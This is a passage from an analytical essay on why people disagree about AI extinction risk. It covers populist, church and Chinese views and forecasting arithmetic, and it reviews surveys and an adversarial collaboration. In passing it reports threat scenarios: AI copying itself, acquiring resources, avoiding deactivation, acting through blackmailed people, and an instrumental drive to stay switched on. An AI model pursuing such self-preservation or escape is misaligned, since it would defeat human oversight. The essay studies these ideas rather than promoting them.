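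The claim about diffusion holds up better. Narayanan had predicted that AI would keep improving at tasks whose results a computer can check, and a formal proof is the purest example. A proof also doesn't have to be adopted by a hospital or approved by a regulator. Braverman, whose response resembles Narayanan's, objects that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and wants them to decide what they want to happen. A month before the Riemann proof, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), Narayanan still presented AI as similar enough to past revolutions for their history to be a guide. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had complained about readers who adopted their view because one model, GPT-5, disappointed them. By the same reasoning, a single proof shouldn't make anyone abandon that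 view, though a series of proofs is harder to dismiss.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will go on gaining abilities until it can do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it does, "human control" may become a cost that companies cut. Vinge made a similar argument about competition in 1993. AI research is the most worrying case, because the companies do much of it themselves and can use a new model there the day it is ready, without waiting for the rest of society. Narayanan answers that keeping people in control will take policy and hard politics, and that nothing guarantees success. He also openly limits his thesis, saying it holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the pattern. This leaves the most dangerous scenario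 largely outside his theory.

The label also has opponents on the left. Watters (2026) rejects it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education. A person can accept Narayanan's forecast and still object to who is deploying the technology.

### Populists

AI populists mainly ask who gave AI companies the right to make decisions about AI. Sun describes an odd coalition of unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by artificial companions, environmentalists who oppose data centres, and people who want states to keep the power to regulate. They don't need to agree about what AI can do, because they all object to a few very rich men making these decisions alone.

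On the right, Bannon has complained to his listeners that opening a nail salon in Washington involves more restrictions than building the most dangerous technology in history. On the left, Sanders released a Senate staff report in October 2025 warning that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff got that figure by asking ChatGPT to assess occupations, so it is a poor forecast. Sanders later called for a moratorium on new data centres. Gebru, in her interview with Duran, argues that data centres do great environmental damage and aren't really necessary.

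Populists seldom put a number on the risk of extinction. When company leaders say their product may kill everyone and keep building it, populists take this as an admission of recklessness and care little whether the leaders' estimate is 2% or 20%. They assume that concentrated private power is the main cause of the problem. If so, sharing the gains and letting communities refuse AI would solve much of it. These measures would not address Yudkowsky's fear, however, because an uncontrollable machine is just as dangerous when the public owns it.

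A left-wing critic may call AI overhyped and also say that it will take everyone's job. These claims are more compatible than they seem, because an employer can replace a good worker with a bad system if the system is cheap enough.

Data centres may be the wrong target for protests against AI. In *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem* (Mounk, 2026), Masley argues that fears about AI's water use are overblown, though he takes the effect of its growing electricity demand on the climate more seriously. A town that blocks a data centre may only move it to the next county. Sun doesn't think such protests are the smartest way to make AI safer either, but she defends the protesters, arguing that they know nobody at an AI company and have no other way to influence the industry. Most office workers today have nobody to bargain for them, whereas many factory workers in the twentieth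 century had unions that could trade consent to automation for safer jobs and higher pay.

Sun worries about what happens when anger has no outlet. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and someone fired on the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. Universal basic income, the industry's favourite remedy, may not calm people down. Many researchers Sun knows in San Francisco are excited about it, but she says it polls very badly because most Americans want to work. People also ask her where the promised cancer cure is. The populists and Vox's accelerationists are both waiting for that cure, and the accelerationists argue that slowing AI would delay it.

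Populist and religious objections often come from the same people. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, speakers attacked AI over unemployment, censorship and transhumanism, and priests, ministers and rabbis gave blessings.

### Churches

The Vatican's fullest statement on AI is *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two of its departments published in January 2025. It objects to measuring intelligence by performance, as the Turing test does. The Vatican holds that human intelligence belongs to a whole person who has a body, lives among others and seeks the truth, while AI only carries out tasks. It also holds that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and doesn't depend on skill or success. The note therefore insists that people stay responsible for what machines do. It also warns against turning AI into an idol, and says AI might tempt people more than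 the old idols did because it can talk.

Pope Leo XIV has taken a particular interest in AI. After his election, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, who defended workers during the industrial revolution. In his January 2026 message for the Church's World Communications Day, he warned that overly affectionate chatbots can shape people's emotions without their noticing. He said the challenge concerned human nature more than technology.

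American evangelicals have said similar things with a more practical focus. A 2019 statement from the Southern Baptists' public policy arm said that nobody should assign a machine human worth or moral agency, or use technology to usurp the stewardship that God gave to people. In May 2025 the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump supporting powerful AI tools that cure diseases but opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. They are close to the AI safety community on superintelligence and to the accelerationists on medicine.

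If people's worth comes from God and not from their abilities, no machine can reduce it, so the argument from dignity has to explain what harm AI could do. Catholic teaching holds that people cannot lose their dignity but others can violate it, as when an employer treats workers as a cost to eliminate. A reader without any faith can accept much of this. Dispatches makes a secular version of the argument, that AI puts "product above process" even though people grow by thinking and making things for themselves.

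The theology may also make believers too relaxed about loss of control. A system that carries out tasks without understanding them can still defeat the people who built it, and Wiener's 1960 warning didn't depend on machines having souls. *Antiqua et Nova* partly guards against this mistake by saying that autonomous weapons may pose an existential risk. Still, the churches mostly object to machines making moral decisions at all, and that objection doesn't depend on how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe.

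### Chinese views of loss of control

Chinese officials openly discuss the risk of losing control of AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. A national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 went further, warning that future systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. The 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Officials also worry about the Communist Party losing control of what AI systems produce, and the government's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". The Chinese public seems less anxious about AI than the American public. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more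 benefits than drawbacks, against 39% in the United States. The result is weak evidence about fears of superintelligence because the question was about everyday products, and online panels in China overrepresent educated city dwellers. Sun, who spent weeks interviewing people there, hesitates to call the mood optimism and describes it as pragmatism among people who think the technology is coming whatever they do.

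## How starting assumptions lead to different estimates of the risk

Estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity combine several judgments, and modest differences in each can multiply into a large difference in the result. Two people who agree about everything AI can do today can therefore reach estimates that differ a hundredfold, even if neither has made an arithmetic mistake or has a stake in the answer.

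### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an AI catastrophe this century requires four things. Someone builds AI far more capable than people. That AI turns out to have goals that conflict with ours. Nobody notices and corrects the problem in time. Finally, the AI manages to kill nearly everyone or to make recovery impossible. The chance of a catastrophe is then the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given that the first has happened, and so on to the end. Someone who gives each step a chance of 0.8 gets

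0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41,

or 41%. Someone who gives each step 0.3 gets

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8%. The second person is hardly complacent, since three in ten is a high chance for any of these steps. On each step the two differ by a factor of less than three, but their conclusions differ by a factor of about 50. With a fifth step the factor would be about 135.

This method can easily give too low a number. People may judge each step on its own and forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. An AI that has already outwitted its makers is more likely to manage the last step than an AI picked at random. A single chain also covers only one route to disaster. If there were five independent routes, each with a 0.8% chance, the total would be about 4%.

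There is also a prior question, which is whether a multi-step argument about something unprecedented deserves any trust at all. A person who has doubts can mix the argument's answer with whatever they would have said without it:

estimate = trust × argument's answer + (1 − trust) × fallback answer.

Take someone who accepts 0.8 for every step, but who thinks that arguments of this kind are reliable only one time in a hundred and would otherwise say 0.1%. Their estimate is

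0.01 × 41% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.5%.

This person doesn't object to any particular step, yet is less worried than the person who gave each step a probability of 0.3. With 90% trust in the argument, the estimate would be 37%. Such distrust is reasonable, because many elaborate predictions about technology have failed. But the fallback estimate of 0.1% also needs justification. Nobody has observed what happens when machines become more capable than people, so there is no more direct evidence for 0.1% than for 41%.

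### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk and asked them to work out why. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents state each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would move each of them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

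Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics. Nine were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, and two were experts in relevant fields. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament, and had impressed the organisers or other contestants with their reasoning. The organisers expected the other 11 to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of this second group, and the organisers then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew about AI. Since the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

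All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. That definition is much stricter than the one most people in the debate use. For example, it excludes a world in which AI ruled over billions of comfortable but powerless people. One reader of the institute's summary, who thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction, found the focus on extinction confusing.

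The participants argued on an online forum and in regular one-to-one video calls, most of them with a moderator. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
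| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. At least some of those scholars had run new studies together and had the results to respond to, while the AI participants mostly had each other's arguments.

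Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The evidence counts moderately against the first, that the two sides had not listened to or understood each other. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side gave. Most participants were also satisfied with the opposing group. A person can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. Even so, it is hard to argue that these sceptics had never heard the case for concern.

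### What would change their minds

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, there should be cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the groups closer to agreement. The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would consider the long-term risk if it happened.

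The best crux was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The researchers ranked all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant by how much this question would reduce their disagreement. The pair in the middle of the ranking, given the aliases Blake and Yael, illustrates how the answer would affect each side.

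| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate of catastrophe before knowing | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A positive finding would drive the two further apart, because it would alarm Yael and barely affect Blake. They would converge only if evaluators found nothing and Yael relaxed. The researchers combined the two forecasts into a 22% chance of a positive finding, which makes the expected gap

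0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

That is about one point less than at the start. The published reduction is slightly larger, at 1.2 points, so the best question anyone found would remove only roughly 5% of this pair's original disagreement.

Blake was harder to move than most sceptics. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. A tenfold rise has to be unlikely. Someone who says 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later saying 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%.

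Learning how far AI's abilities had progressed would do surprisingly little to resolve the disagreement. The concerned group gave AI a 10% chance of solving certain new mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. But the median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% after such a success and 0.10% without one, while the concerned group expected to be slightly less worried after it. Participants also disagreed about whether some evidence should raise or lower their concern. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would become more worried about extinction and eight would become less worried. Some thought such growth would mean that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others thought it would mean that such AI was about to become dangerous.

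The most informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. If the median superforecaster came to see at least a 5% chance of extinction, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate to 1%. If three out of five named alignment researchers, including Nate Soares, halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic would not move. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if their arguments weren't convincing now, a later change of mind wouldn't necessarily be convincing either. The superforecasters would influence the concerned group somewhat more than the alignment researchers would influence the sceptics.

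Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants would more likely see a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than simply copy it. That is a sensible way to use other people's judgment, but it also means that an announcement in 2030 could be strong evidence to one group without being evidence to the other at all.

### The same fears on different dates

The evidence was much stronger for the third explanation, that the groups disagree about the longer term. Both groups expected similar technology by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with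 three sceptics answering "never".

A sceptic who expects AI this capable within the century therefore has to explain what would hold it back for another 350 years. Some argued that the last few per cent of tasks would be important and hard to automate, as self-driving cars have shown. Others said AI would need robots to gain power over physical things, and that robots would take much longer to develop. The concerned group replied that AI could act through computer networks and through people it had paid or blackmailed, and that it would improve itself quickly once it could do research. The median sceptic also saw a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision not to. The concerned group put this chance at 4%.

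The groups came closest to agreeing when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below four out of ten because of AI.

| Median chance of at least one such outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
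| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Over the whole thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows do not add up exactly because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.) The table helps explain why several sceptics objected to the label and considered themselves worried about AI. But the agreement is limited, because it covers many outcomes that people could survive, and forecasts for the year 3000 are little more than guesses. The two groups would also give a government different advice, since only someone who expects the danger in 2300 rather than 2045 can wait for better evidence.

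The groups also disagreed about what a capable AI would want, so dates explain only part of the difference between their estimates. Sceptics argued that the range of possible goals is vast and that few of them require getting rid of people. Blake asked who in their right mind would hunt down every last cockroach on Earth. The concerned side answered that an AI wouldn't need to hate us, because it might want the land and energy we use or see us as a possible threat. One sceptic put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, which he thought a few of his fellow sceptics would find high. This figure covers only one step in a chain like the one above, and most concerned participants would put it far higher.

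### What counts as an extraordinary claim

The fourth explanation was that the groups have different worldviews, which shape their opinions on much more than AI. Both agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they found it extraordinary to say that a species hundreds of thousands of years old will die out within decades. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and thought the extraordinary claim was that people will be fine alongside something much more intelligent.

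Neither starting point settles how large the risk is. Other mammals had no part in designing humans, whereas people are designing AI and can test it as they go. But the many technologies that spread slowly and safely couldn't make plans of their own.

Worldviews also affect which probabilities people multiply to estimate the risk. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that sceptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while people like Teshi list what must go right for it to survive. If survival depends on four things with a chance of 0.8 each, humanity has a 41% chance of surviving and a 59% chance of catastrophe, so chances that seem generous for each step can still produce a frightening total. Both methods should give the same answer if done carefully, but lists of what must go wrong tend to omit other routes to disaster, and lists of what must go right tend to omit second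 chances.

Most sceptics distrusted the whole exercise. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", except perhaps when the theory has solid mathematics behind it. Another sceptic traced his distrust to thought experiments at college. The researchers suspect that training, personality and social incentives also play a part. According to the institute's summary, the sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which may mean they were more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experience, but nobody measured openness or conscientiousness.

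This part of the study is the most interesting but the least secure, because it comes from the researchers' interpretation of the discussions rather than from a test. The participants' forecasts were also unstable. The concerned group twice considered a scenario in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events before 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median participant expected that their estimate of the risk would be 37% if this happened. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Participants also predicted that new policies would barely change their estimates, but several then changed them because of new interest from policymakers. The main finding, that months of contact barely changed the gap between the groups, doesn't depend on these hypothetical forecasts.

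### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

A larger survey of 111 people who work on AI, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), found a similar division. It asked about nine statements and defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at science, engineering and mathematics research. People who thought future AI would be a tool without its own goals also tended to think that we could always turn it off and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. Others tended to see AI as an "uncontrollable agent", expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

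The two views are tendencies more than camps. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two answers are consistent, since people can exaggerate a real danger.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AIs with very different goals would all benefit from staying switched on and gathering resources. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. Those who knew the safety literature worried more. For instance, 15% of people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

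Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the survey can't establish that cause. People who were already worried may have been more likely to read the literature. The safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms from their work, could also account for part of the pattern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer.

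Only one part of the survey tested cause and effect. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A short passage is a weak test of what years of reading might do. The adversarial collaboration was a better test, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their minds. They had already stayed sceptical through one tournament, so others might respond differently. Still, ignorance can't be the whole explanation. A sceptic could also use Field's argument against the safety researchers, who knew less than their colleagues about some standard ideas in machine learning.

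The sample is another reason for caution. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and those with strong feelings about AI safety may have been the most likely to reply. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them had taken part in one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. The differences between safety researchers and the other respondents may therefore reflect that programme as much as the views of safety researchers in general.

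### Values behind the forecasts

An older explanation, the cultural theory of risk, traces these differences to people's ideas about how society should work. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed it in their book *Risk and Culture* in the early 1980s. They argued that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, and that people pick out the ones that threaten their preferred way of life or discredit their opponents. According to the theory, people who dislike inequality readily see danger in what big companies do, while people who prize individual freedom and enterprise see less danger there and more in regulation. The legal scholar Dan Kahan later tested related ideas with surveys. In a 2012 study of views on climate change, Kahan and colleagues found that the people with the best grasp of science and numbers were the most divided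 along cultural lines.

The theory fits parts of the AI debate well. Accelerationists value enterprise and fear regulators, while populists and many AI ethics researchers distrust concentrated wealth and fear the companies. The theory fits the AI safety community less well, because some of that community's founders were libertarians who came to fear the technology they had wanted free of government interference. Bannon and Sanders both want AI companies under control, though they would disagree about most ways of organising society.

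Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) present evidence in *Why They Disagree* that seems to count against the theory. They collected what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks between April 2018 and March 2026, and used language models to break each argument into its premises. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by different speakers, and used the models to find where the premises of each pair conflicted. Of the root disagreements, meaning those that didn't follow from another disagreement, about 40% concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% facts about the past or present, and 11% values. Facts about the past or present made up a much larger share of the premises, at nearly 39%.

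In a typical disagreement, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy differ over how suddenly AI will become powerful and whether people could recover from a failure, though both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. He imagines personal AI assistants that block manipulative AIs the way a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy says that a fatal mistake allows no second attempt, and he compares controlling a superintelligence for ever to building a perpetual motion machine.

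The podcast's guests are mostly scientists, entrepreneurs and commentators whom one host found interesting, so arguments from groups such as churches or unions are probably rare. Two reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but extracting an argument is easier than deciding where two arguments conflict. The method did find more disputes about values on another subject, AI companionship, where people disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can count as a real one. But that subject had too few arguments to rule out chance.

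Koçak and colleagues think the cultural explanation would not have predicted their results on existential risk. That seems too strong. If Douglas, Wildavsky and Kahan are right, values influence what people believe about causes and consequences. A person who distrusts regulators will find it more plausible that the market will produce safe AI, but usually won't mention that distrust when asked about extinction, so the argument would look like a dispute about cause and effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure people's values independently and check whether they predict estimates of the risk among people who know the same amount about AI.

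Koçak and colleagues expect forecasts to improve as events unfold, and research to narrow disagreements about cause and effect, unless the debate first becomes a conflict of identities. Kahan's study gives less reason to hope that better evidence will bring people together, because the participants best equipped to weigh the evidence on climate change were the most divided.

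## Whether membership biases a person's estimate of the risk

People in the AI safety community usually estimate a much higher risk of catastrophe than other AI researchers do. This gap could arise in several ways, not all of which involve bad reasoning, although critics often take it as a sign of bias. People who are already worried may be more likely to join (selection). Members may copy each other's opinions (deference). They may also have a motive to believe in the danger, such as a salary, admiration or the hope of living forever. These explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers can test them separately.

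### Selection

Imagine 1,000 engineers who disagree about AI. A hundred of them put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other 900 put it at 1%, so their average is

(100 × 30% + 900 × 1%) ÷ 1,000 = 3.9%.

Then a field grows up to reduce the risk. Half of the worried engineers join it, and so do 2% of the rest, who like the pay or the puzzles. That makes 50 worried people and 18 relaxed ones, with an average of

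(50 × 30% + 18 × 1%) ÷ 68 ≈ 22%.

Nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly, yet anyone who asks the field how dangerous AI is will hear a number almost six times the engineers' average. The engineers who stayed behind are now slightly unrepresentative too. Their average is

(50 × 30% + 882 × 1%) ÷ 932 ≈ 2.6%,

so a reporter who avoids the field to get an unbiased view will hear a number that is a bit too low.

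Correcting for selection means using the estimates of all 1,000 engineers, including the 68. Even then, 3.9% is only what engineers think. The field's 22% might be closer to the truth if the worried hundred had studied the question for years and the rest for only an afternoon.

Real audiences can select themselves even more strongly. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the risk before the talk was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 had a median of 5%.

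Selection doesn't explain that whole gap, because the Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, and the surveys were more than two years apart. But answers to a second question also suggest selection. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Harvard undergraduates answered the identical question in 2024, about 40% did. People who knew little about the subject arrived just as worried as those who knew a lot, so the talk's title seems to have attracted worried people at every level of knowledge.

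### What AI researchers say when someone asks all of them

The best-known survey of AI researchers in general is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Katja Grace leads the survey at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 her team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50, and 2,778 people, or 15%, replied. Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about extinction.

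| How likely is it that... | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes it? | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second median should be no higher than the first, but it is twice as high. Adding a limit of 100 years did not change the median. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but many of them seem to have picked a number to express "unlikely but not negligible". The median for a similar question was also 5% in 2016, when AI could do far less.

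Several researchers objected to the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Open Philanthropy had paid for it, and AI Impacts had received money from other backers of effective altruism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions took a doomer's point of view. For some, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that Grace's team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

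Dietterich is right about some of the questions, but the three in the table don't ask anyone to assume that such machines will exist. Mitchell's conferences are small compared with the ones Grace's team used, so adding them would probably have changed the median very little. The funding is a fair reason for suspicion, but to show that it mattered, a critic needs to explain how it could have changed the numbers. The obvious possibility is that worried researchers were more willing to reply.

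Grace answers this charge in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risks. About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit when extinction came up. She accepts that safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but only about 10% of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. Her best evidence is that people who had given that subject little or no thought also had a median estimate of 5%.

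People who had thought about it a lot had a median of 9%, according to Grace and colleagues. Selection would produce a gap like this, because worried people have more reason to think about the subject, but so would good arguments that people only meet once they start thinking. (One table in their paper suggests a much larger gap on a related question. It has 71% of those who had thought a lot, and 34% of those who had thought little, giving extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%. That is impossible if the next table is right, because it puts both groups' median at 5%.)

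A rough calculation shows how much a biased response could matter. Half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. Suppose that researchers with this view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Among all the researchers Grace's team contacted, their true share would then be

(0.5 ÷ 2) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 2 + 0.5) = 1/3.

The median would fall below 5%, but a third of AI researchers would still see a risk that nobody would accept from a new aeroplane. Mitchell also suspected that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer. An earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), partly supports her. Its respondents had less citation impact than the researchers who didn't respond, and more often worked at universities.

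### Probability and priority

A larger survey seems to show the opposite. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers around the world, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, ahead of misuse, misinformation and lost jobs.

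The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O’Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. AI Impacts replies that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, while the London team reports 7.6%. Both figures are correct. The team wrote to 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey, and 4,260 ended up in the final data:

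7,595 ÷ 99,516 ≈ 7.6%

4,260 ÷ 99,516 ≈ 4.3%.

Grace's 15% response rate counts everyone who gave any answer, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison. That is still only half her rate, and the London team did not pay participants.

Even with perfect samples, both surveys could be right, because Grace's team asked how likely extinction was and the London survey asked which risk worried researchers most. Suppose every AI researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and a 95% chance that it will spread false information widely during elections, and that they all worry more about the false information. Grace's survey would then give a median of 5%, and the London survey would find nobody who worried most about extinction. Grace's own data show a similar pattern. When her team asked how much concern various problems deserved over the next thirty years, false information came top,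 with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme".

The London figure also depends on how finely the team sorted the answers. They used about fifty categories, so no category could be very large. Answers about aligning and controlling AI made up another 4.0%, and answers about humans losing their agency 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 8.4%, slightly less than misinformation. (Merging malicious use with misuse would produce a much larger group, of about 20%.)

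Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sums up the result as "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because a person who names one greatest worry can have several others. According to the article, the answers were valuable as a guide to what researchers currently worry about, not as predictions. The London team also has views of its own. It presents the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety community's focus and wants policymakers to work on present harms instead of speculating about future ones. Its data are as useful as Grace's, and its conclusions deserve the same caution.

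A 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths among people alive today, so it is odd for someone who believes the risk is that high to worry more about misinformation. Some may see extinction as too distant to concern them, or may think more about harms they can do something about. Others may not mean 5% literally. In one study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when the researchers first showed them the odds of other rare events. Grace doubts that this affects her survey much, because someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Her argument applies to people who round their estimates, but not to people who use 5% as a figure of speech.

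Most AI researchers in both surveys were optimistic. In Grace's survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though many of them also saw a real chance of disaster. In London's survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

Both surveys are now old. Grace repeated hers in 2024 but had not published the results when she wrote her FAQ in 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, while 38% preferred faster progress. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. If opinion did shift, selection into the AI safety community can't easily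 explain it, because the surveys covered AI researchers in general.

### Deference

Suppose five people study the risk for themselves and fifty others each adopt the opinion of one of the five. The fifty add no evidence. Averaging many opinions works because independent people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but people who copy an opinion also copy its mistakes.

The fifty may be worth even less than five if most of them copy the same person. Say thirty follow a famous researcher and five follow each of the other four. One opinion then has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.1 each. If the five original thinkers are equally reliable, the number of independent opinions in the crowd is effectively

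1 ÷ (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5.

A newcomer can reasonably trust an expert, since nobody can check everything, but it is a mistake to count the newcomer's agreement as a second expert opinion.

Some members of the AI safety community defer to others, as the organisers of its reading groups admit. If they copied one another's numbers, their estimates should cluster, but the answers from the 2026 summit on existential risk were widely scattered. It is easier to copy a way of thinking, such as which dangers are worth estimating, and that would still leave the estimates far apart. Sceptics defer too. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, they expected to change their views if superforecasters did, much as the concerned group expected to follow alignment researchers.

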